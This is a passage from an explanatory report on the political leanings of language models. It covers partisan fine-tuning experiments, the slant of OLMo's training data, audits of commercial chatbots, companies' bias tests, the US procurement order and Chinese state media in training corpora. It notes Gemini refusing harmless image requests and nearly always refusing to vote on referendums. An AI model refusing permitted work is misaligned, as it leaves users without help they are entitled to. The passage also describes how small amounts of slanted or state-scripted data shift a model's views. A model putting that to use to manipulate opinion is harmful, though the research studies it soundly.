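The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts caught slightly more hate speech against Black people, Muslims and Jews than the left-leaning copies did, but it was less accurate because it raised more false alarms. About 24% of the posts it flagged as hateful towards Black people were harmless, compared with 18% for the copy trained on left-leaning news. A website that used it would mainly delete more harmless posts about minorities. The detectors differed most clearly in how much hate speech against Christians they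 missed. The left-leaning copies missed 26% of it, and the right-leaning ones missed 18% and 21%. A different cutoff would change the balance between missed posts and false alarms, as it does in face search.

Feng and colleagues report that each side's misinformation detectors were stricter with the other side's media. In one of the paper's examples, both right-leaning copies missed a false claim by Trump about record crime, which the left-leaning copies and the original caught. In another, only the left-leaning copies missed a false claim by Senator Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint.

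The overall figures are less striking, and some rest on very few items. The accuracies printed for *National Review*, a conservative magazine, are what one would get from 27 items, so a single item is worth almost four points. The other percentages can be worked back in the same way, which gives about 607 items from five left-leaning outlets and 222 from five right-leaning ones. Pooling them produces these accuracies:

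| Text added to RoBERTa | Items from left-leaning outlets | Items from right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.5% | 90.5% |

The right-leaning copies were one to two points better than the left-leaning copies at judging items from left-leaning outlets. On items from right-leaning outlets, the copy trained on left-leaning news beat the one trained on right-leaning news by 3.6 points, or eight items. But of the copies trained on Reddit, the right-leaning one was ahead by two items. This is mostly the pattern that Feng and colleagues describe, but chance could account for much of it.

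Researchers testing newer models have mostly replaced partisan training with role-play, telling the model to answer as a person with certain politics. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, became more sensitive to hate speech against the side they were playing. A smaller Llama flagged more posts of every kind when it played someone on the left. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), which tested posts that combine images and text, found almost no effect. Because the model takes a side on request in these tests, they can't show how a skewed corpus would change what it does unasked. The second paper calls for a direct comparison between role-play and political pretraining.

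### Combining models with different leanings

Feng and colleagues propose a "partisan ensemble", in which models with different leanings judge each item together. They do not recommend deleting partisan text from training data, because that could amount to censorship and exclude people from political debate. On the three tests, the ensemble's balanced accuracy was 90.2%, 91.8% and 90.9%, which was 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than that of the best single partisan model. The ensemble takes more computation to run, and people may have to settle cases on which the models disagree.

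The political variety may not have produced this gain. Combining several models usually improves accuracy even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start training, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Feng and colleagues compared the ensemble only with single models. A fairer test would compare it with an ensemble of the same number of models, all trained on the same text.

They also suggest choosing the added text to suit the task. To detect white-supremacist posts, for instance, a developer could train a model further on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. The results for hate speech against Black people and Muslims give this only mixed support, because the left-leaning copies raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more hate speech.

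### A few thousand examples for larger models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are very small by current standards, and later researchers have shifted the political leanings of larger models with far less text. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used Llama3-8B and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, along with right-leaning posts from Truth Social, the platform founded by Trump, and left-leaning posts from Reddit. Training a model on unstructured text, the closest any of these later studies comes to repeating Feng's method on a newer model, had little of the intended effect. But the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so retraining the whole model might have shifted it further.

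Question-and-answer examples worked much better. A larger model, Llama3-70B, picked suitable posts and wrote a question for each, which gave 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones. It also wrote smaller sets of 2,800 and 2,300 questions, each with one answer to imitate and one to avoid. Training on either kind of dataset moved the models in the intended direction on the political compass. GPT-4 also rated answers to a few questions from 0 (far left) to 20 (far right), and the ratings of Llama's answers approached 20 after right-leaning training. This second test was narrow, because the paper lists only five questions, one of them twice, and the others ask about Trump, Sanders and the Republican Party.

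Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, avoided the compass's fixed answers in their main test. They had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics, trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 pairs of questions and answers from one side, and then let the models answer freely. GPT-4 labelled each answer left, right or neutral, and the score was

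score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers.

A model with 60% left-leaning answers and 10% right-leaning ones would score −0.5. Both models leaned left at first, but training on right-leaning data reversed this, and on some topics GPT-3.5 moved almost the full two points of the scale. The shift also spread between topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science, although the researchers had removed training questions that touched on other topics. Training on 100 examples was enough to produce a shift, and so was training on data in which only 2% of the examples were partisan.

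GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have been recognising its own style. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three people and two other models and found high agreement. They also used the political compass test as a check.

A thousand answers probably had more effect than millions of words of news because they trained the model to do what the test measured, which was to give an opinion when asked. Training on news articles mostly teaches a model to write more news articles. If this explanation is right, a slant in the few thousand examples used for post-training could affect a chatbot more than a much larger slant in its pretraining corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every pretraining and post-training dataset it examined.

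Training on text that hardly seems political can also affect a model's political answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models trained on harmless-looking material about a single subject, such as economics, with a left-wing or right-wing slant. When asked leading questions, the models gave extreme answers on other subjects. One trained on right-leaning economics attributed racial inequality mainly to differences in skills and preferences, and one trained on left-leaning economics defended the threat of political violence. Training on examples about taste in music had similar effects.

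Training a model to prefer certain sports teams did not clearly shift its politics, unlike training it on musical taste. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to prefer teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. They had predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions chosen in advance, the two copies gave similar answers to most, with no clear lean either way, though both occasionally gave radical answers. Perhaps people's writing links politics more closely to music than to sports teams, which gave the model a stronger association to draw on, but neither study measured how often the topics appear together in the pretraining data.

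## The political content of OLMo 2's training data and the leaning of today's chatbots

OLMo 2 is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models' training data, so outsiders can check whether an ordinary corpus has a political slant. The experiment with partisan news could not show this because the researchers had chosen the slant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (first published in 2025), Tanise Ceron and colleagues found almost three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus, and almost twelve for every one in its first set of post-training examples. The model's answers to policy questions also leaned left.

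Most commercial chatbots also lean left when they fill in political questionnaires, though some other tests give different results. Because the developers keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the leaning comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

### Sampling and labelling the corpus

OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus takes up 22.4 terabytes, too much to label in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew random documents by reservoir sampling. To pick 300,000 documents, a program keeps the first 300,000 it reads. It then adds each later document, the k-th in the corpus, with probability 300,000 / k, replacing a random document in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection, and the documents don't have to be counted first. The researchers left out collections of code and mathematics and removed non-English text.

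In the latest version of the study, two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-31B, label each document as left, right or neutral. They are instructed to look for partisan wording ("death tax" suggests the right, "estate tax" the left), support for party positions and one-sided coverage. If one model answers "neutral" and the other answers "left" or "right", the document gets the partisan label. If one answers "left" and the other "right", it gets Gemma's label. "Neutral" includes everything without political content, which is most of the corpus.

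The table gives the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning documents at each training stage for OLMo 2 and its successor, OLMo 3. In the first post-training stage, the model imitates example conversations. In the next, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

| | OLMo 2, left / right | Left per right | OLMo 3, left / right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.3% / 1.5% | 2.8 | 3.8% / 2.2% | 1.8 |
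| Later pretraining | 5.3% / 1.7% | 3.1 | 3.1% / 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Example conversations | 1.5% / 0.1% | 11.8 | 2.3% / 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of answers | 1.8% / 0.3% | 6.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% | 4.5 |

Two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, were trained on corpora that barely overlap with OLMo's. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in those corpora too, by 2.3 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 respectively.

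The samples are so large that chance hardly affects the ratios, but labelling errors might. In a test on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the two labelling models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real skew may be larger than the table shows. A left-leaning labeller might label left-leaning prose as neutral. The models also assigned 14% of the neutral articles to one side or the other. That error rate is probably lower in the pretraining sample, since a recipe is surely easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress. But neutral documents make up about 94% of that sample, so if the models mislabelled just 2% of them, those errors would account for a third of all the documents labelled partisan.

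The labels also follow American party politics. An article defending public healthcare may count as left-leaning even if the main conservative party in its country of origin would agree with it.

To check the direction of the skew, Ceron and colleagues looked at documents from 94 of the most-visited American news sites. They called a site left-leaning if raters had judged more of its articles left than right. In OLMo 3's main corpus, left-leaning sites supplied 85% of the partisan documents from this group. But 74 of the 94 sites counted as left-leaning, so equal contributions from every site would have given 79%. The news portion of the corpus seems to lean left mainly because most big American news sites do by this measure, and only a little because the corpus draws more heavily on some sites than on others.

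### Policy stances in the data and in the answers

A single left-right label is crude, so the researchers also had a language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. The next table shows the percentage in favour among documents that took a side, based on the researchers' counts for OLMo 2. Support for the first four policies counts as left-leaning, and support for the last four as right-leaning.

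| | Main pretraining | Example conversations | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More social welfare | 77% | 92% | 89% |
| International cooperation | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| Environmental protection | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| Law and order | 42% | 31% | 39% |
| Free markets | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Spending restraint | 22% | 23% | 11% |
| Limits on immigration | 41% | 16% | 32% |

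All 24 figures fall on the left-leaning side, though the pretraining corpus was fairly evenly divided on immigration and on law and order. The example conversations are more one-sided on most issues and focus more on civil rights and minority protections, which account for 58% of their stances, compared with 28% in the pretraining corpus. In OLMo 3's data, common topics among the political examples include clusters of words such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". Many of these examples probably teach the model to politely decline prejudiced requests. A developer can include them for safety without meaning to take a political side, but the labels may still count them as left-leaning.

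To find the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and drew 30 answers each time, which made 2,160 answers per statement. So much variation answers most of the objection that a model's politics depend on how someone asks. The data got a score on the same scale, from −1 to 1:

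stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against).

Across the eight policies, the scores of OLMo 3's base model correlated at 0.92 with those of its main pretraining corpus. After the model was trained on the example conversations, its scores correlated at 0.96 with theirs. OLMo 2 showed a similar pattern. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66, which chance could explain, and many of its answers were unusable.

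A correlation of 0.92 can arise without a close match from issue to issue. A hypothetical model that supported all four left-leaning policies and opposed all four right-leaning ones, all equally strongly, would have a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus, calculated from the counts behind the table. The high correlations therefore show that model and corpus lean the same way, but provide little evidence about whether the model leans furthest where the corpus does. One sign that it might is that law and order had the weakest stance both in most of the data and in the models' answers. The pretraining corpora are also so alike, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, that a model could match another developer's corpus about as well as its own.

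Ceron and colleagues say plainly that their correlations do not establish a cause, and they leave retraining experiments to future work.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

The leaning could also come from the people and programs that judge a model's answers after pretraining. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found evidence for this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared these with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups. Their measure was

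alignment = average over questions of [1 − D / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of answer options, in order, and D is the average number of steps by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, the public splits evenly between the second and third, and the model always picks the third. Half of the answers must move one step, so D is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

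The base models most resembled people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had moved towards liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. One of them assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden's performance as president, although Americans were divided on it. The shift fits what OpenAI had published about its raters, who were mostly young university graduates. But OpenAI's post-training also included example answers, and Santurkar and colleagues had no access to the data, so they could not separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of the examples.

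*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models started near the centre and moved left when trained to follow instructions. That result seems to conflict with OLMo 3, whose base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished model. Both findings could be right, because base models follow instructions poorly and give inconsistent answers. A score near the centre may mean that a model has no leaning, or that its answers are too inconsistent to show one reliably.

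In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues tested reward models, which are programs that score answers during post-training in place of a human rater. They gave the models about 13,000 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Publicly available reward models, trained on people's preferences, tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. More surprisingly, so did reward models that the researchers had trained only to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets of mostly everyday and scientific facts. The bias was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

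This may be because left-leaning statements on some of these topics are more often accurate, or because the reward models inherited the leaning from their pretraining data. Fulay and colleagues built their truthfulness models from Pythia, whose pretraining corpus has 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Ceron's count. A reward model that learned from such text might associate the style of careful, factual writing with the left even before it was trained on examples of true and false statements. The experiment does show that a developer can introduce a political leaning in post-training without asking anyone for a political judgement.

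In a 2025 study, Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda compared models' answers in Polish and Swedish to separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training. Polish text comes mostly from a conservative society and Swedish text from a liberal one. If pretraining data matter, a model should answer more conservatively in Polish, and GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 was more liberal overall, which Walker and Timoneda attribute to OpenAI's post-training, but the difference between the languages remained. Post-training apparently shifted the answers without removing what the model had learned from each language's texts. However, the difference might also arise because a model infers from the language of a question what the user would like to hear.

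These findings fit together if pretraining gives a model its initial leaning and post-training usually strengthens it. In OLMo's case, skewed data partly explains the effect of post-training too, because the example conversations used there lean further left than the web pages used in pretraining. Models from companies that keep their data secret may have acquired a similar leaning in a different way.

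### Where current chatbots stand

Barmettler's own study, from June 2026, is one of the broadest recent tests of models' political leaning, and it gave two different results. In the first part, 66 models answered a questionnaire from the Swiss voting-advice website Smartvote, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models formed one small cluster to the left of the average member, closest to two centrist parties. Chinese and Western models did not differ noticeably. The leading models agreed with one another more than politicians of the same party do.

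In the second part, Barmettler gave nine leading models the government's short summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so the main analysis excludes it. The other eight no longer agreed most with the left. Compared with the questionnaire, their agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and by 6 with the centre-right FDP, and five of the eight now agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

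Barmettler concludes that models are progressive on abstract questions and cautious about concrete decisions. Some of the difference may come from the format, because the questionnaire allowed "rather yes" and "rather no" and the referendums did not. Two models also skew the results by voting no on most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 and Mistral rejected 40. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual majority in 47 of 48 votes, perhaps because its training data included many of the results.

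American tests show a clearer partisan pattern. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score 40 presidential actions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The scores rated each action's effect on Americans over 50 years, from −5 to 5. All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order. Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, those of Trump's first term −0.67 and those of his second −2.95.

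The scores were stable, with two different configurations giving the same action opposite signs on the same day in only about 4% of comparisons. This does not show that they were neutral, because the averages depend partly on which actions were scored. Claude Opus 5 helped choose the 40 actions, picking those it considered most consequential. A different list for each administration could have produced different averages from the same chatbots.

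*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, examined what six chatbots wrote about political issues. It found that only Grok's texts were equally close to the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. The paper also cites a similar American test in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. When asked neutrally to write about a proposal, GPT usually wrote a balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote one that only supported it.

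Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the hardest chatbot to place politically. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that some evaluations put it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model among eight. The other chatbots' positions may be shifting slowly. Vasilyev cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out, along with more hedging.

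### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests in late 2025 that measure whether a model treats users and arguments fairly, rather than where it stands on a left-right scale.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. One conservative version says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't at the border. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models' answers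 less objective than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. But most conversations are not about politics. If 1% were, up to one in a hundred political answers could be biased under this estimate. The grade also adds up faults in any direction, so a model that insulted both parties equally would score badly without leaning either way.

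Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made up of 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as one essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the test as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

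| | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In this test Claude graded its own answers and those of its competitors, which could bias the results. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and it agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that never carried out the request. A more serious problem is that Claude ran with standing instructions from Anthropic, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any from their developers. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

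All these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the scores are still useful for comparison with the questionnaires. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the left-leaning answer when it has to choose one. Tests of fairness and tests of leaning can therefore give different results for the same model without either being wrong.

### Equal treatment, public opinion or accuracy

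Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Its own standard is equal treatment of opposing views, so a grader need not decide which view is right. But someone must still decide which requests make a fair pair. Essays for higher and for lower taxes clearly qualify, but essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism do not, because giving both equally strong evidence would mislead the reader. In its guidelines, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". But many people disagree about where such a consensus exists, including on climate policy and gender.

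Santurkar's measure suggests another standard, a match with public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which public a chatbot should match. One that favours high taxes and generous welfare would be well to the left in the United States but nearer the middle in Sweden. Matching a divided public is also difficult in practice. If 60% of people support a policy, a chatbot could support it in 60% of its conversations, but no individual user would be better informed. It could instead describe the split every time, which is reasonable for abortion but a poor answer to a factual question such as whether crime rose last year.

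Researchers have also asked users about slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Perceived slant matters to a company that wants customers from both parties, but it is a weaker guide to actual slant, because partisans may see bias in an accurate answer they dislike.

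The third standard is accuracy, whichever side it favours. On this view, a chatbot that reports a well-established fact is neutral even if only one party accepts it, and treating a true and a false claim equally would be a form of bias. This standard is hard to apply because many political questions mix facts with values or with forecasts nobody can check. Vasilyev's chatbots had instructions to rely on evidence and set politics aside, but they still scored Trump's actions far below Obama's. Their scores could come from slanted training data, a selective list of actions or a sound estimate of the consequences, and the 50-year forecasts that would settle the question can't be checked until the 2060s at the earliest.

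Accuracy usually seems the right standard for factual questions and equal treatment the better one for questions of value, but there is a large disputed area between them. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their corpora contain, but do not recommend balancing them. They think complete neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal space could mean making room for a defence of Nazism. Documentation would at least let outsiders trace a leaning to its source, though developers would still have to decide what to do about it.

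### Google's image generator

Google's attempt to correct for skewed image data failed publicly in February 2024. Image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them, so Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. When users asked for historical scenes, it drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi period, and it gave similarly improbable results for popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

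Google suspended the generation of pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the tuning had failed to account for requests where the pictures clearly should not show a range of people. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought the feature back in August 2024 with a new image model, at first only for paying users.

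The correction was reasonable for some requests. "A person walking a dog" leaves race and sex open, and a generator that always draws the same sort of person is reproducing its data. "A German soldier in 1943" leaves much less open. As in Resnik's example of the nurses, the model learns accurate associations and stereotypes in the same way, so a rule that weakens all associations will damage the accurate ones too. Gemini's errors also show the limits of auditing only a model's outputs. Someone who saw only those pictures might have concluded that Google's training data contained too few white people, but it more likely contained so many that Google had tried to compensate.

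### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. As an example of the problem, it describes a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy and does not regulate what companies offer to the public.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes two requirements for AI models. They must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

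The word "intentionally" limits what the rule covers. Google tuned Gemini deliberately, so a similar case would fall under the rule if officials considered it partisan. A leaning that a model absorbs from millions of web pages is usually unintended. Safety examples that teach a model to reject stereotypes are deliberate, but the two sides dispute whether they encode an ideology. The requirement that models be neutral is broader and could cover a leaning of any origin. The order's two principles can also conflict, because a "truthful" model may not look "nonpartisan" if the accurate answer to a question happens to favour one party.

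The order is now taking effect in government contracts, in a softer form than critics feared. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause around the start of October 2026 and made it mandatory from 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that the GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must supply documents and testing methods on request. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

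Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and told Will that they reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. An official who wanted to exclude a company could choose a definition that ruled it out. The choice of test would matter just as much, because the same models can look left-leaning on a questionnaire, centrist in a referendum and even-handed in paired essays.

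The Pentagon followed with its own guidance in a memo on 20 October. The memo states that compliance is mandatory and provides sample wording for tenders and contracts, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a purchase. Officials must get enough information from a seller to judge whether a model meets the order's principles. Harper notes that, according to the memo, this will probably be harder when the seller did not develop the model, since companies further from the developer generally know less about it.

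## State-controlled media in training data

The US order influences chatbots through purchasing. A government that controls its country's press can influence them without dealing with developers, because the web text used to train models includes some that repeats the government's messages. The evidence is strongest for China. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and further training on news scripted by the Chinese state made a small model's answers more favourable too. Researchers disagree about whether a Russian network of websites has deliberately influenced models in a similar way, and most of its known effect comes from live web search, not training.

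Most of the evidence on China comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which combines a corpus study, a retraining experiment and four output audits.

### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, sometimes gives newspapers articles to print. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

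They looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. A program compared sequences of five consecutive words and counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two documents that each contain 500 different sequences would reach 0.2 by sharing 100 of them. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and one saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

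The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The researchers also report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

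Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matches were shared passages rather than full reprints, which suggests that official phrasing had spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who removed every known government and news site from this corpus would therefore leave most of the state's wording in place.

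### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

Waight and colleagues then audited the output of models from OpenAI and Anthropic for traces of the same text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were most characteristic of the state's articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the other ten. Five models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese corpus. In one case, a model perfectly completed a string of party slogans that included the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds".

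Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, so even a rate of 3% is good evidence that the wording was in that data. But the wording could have come from foreign newspapers and academic papers, which also quote party slogans. The researchers therefore also tested the models on random three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models could complete some of these, which makes it more likely that they were trained on the articles themselves.

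### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, a retraining experiment, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They used the version with 13 billion weights, whose original training data included very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news. Another was trained on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. A third was trained on ordinary web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state's articles. The researchers then gave all the copies the same post-training on English examples so that they could answer questions.

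GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the Chinese text made no difference, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was chosen almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The table summarises the answers to one question, asked in Chinese after training on all 64,000 documents.

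| Added text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative part of the experiment. Both covered similar events in Chinese, so neither subject matter nor language can explain why the scripted articles had a larger effect. The effect of the ordinary pages is harder to interpret. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about their own country even without state influence, but the state also censors the internet these pages came from.

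The 80% measures how often answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts the same as a reversal. This may be one reason the effect looks so much larger than in *PoliTune*, where plain partisan text hardly moved newer models on the political compass. Another possible reason is that Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text that could offset the new articles. It was also trained on them last, and later text tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they say they do not know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

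### The same question in Chinese and English

Answers changed most when the questions were in Chinese. Among the other languages shown, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean. These languages share some written characters, and so some tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the articles. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English.

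Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 each question in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine people judging them could not tell which language the model had used. For questions about China, the judges chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

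In a larger audit, language models judged the answers. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its more capable Claude Opus, so greater capability did not prevent the effect. Several of the tested models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear difference for Britain or the United States. Training on Chinese state media might well make answers about North Korea more favourable, while a tendency to flatter Chinese readers about their own country probably would not.

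The fifth study repeated the audit with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models tested answered more favourably in Chinese. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, Claude 3 Sonnet did so on nearly 75% of the ChatGPT questions and GPT-4o on about 68%. Half of a sample of Chinese users' political requests to ChatGPT were for help writing something, such as a school essay, so the slant can end up in a text whose readers don't know that a chatbot was involved.

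These audits cannot prove that state media caused the difference. As with the gap between Polish and Swedish answers, the model may instead be using the language of the prompt to predict which answer the user would prefer. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation test, the bilingual audit and the comparison between countries on the newest models available in 2026.

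### Languages in which one government dominates

State media should have the most influence on a model in a language that few people use outside one country, especially if the government there also suppresses criticism. If a government publishes 1,000 articles praising its leader and other people have written 1,000 articles about that leader in the same language, half of the training data about the leader in that language is official. If other people have written 99,000, as they might in English, the official share is 1%.

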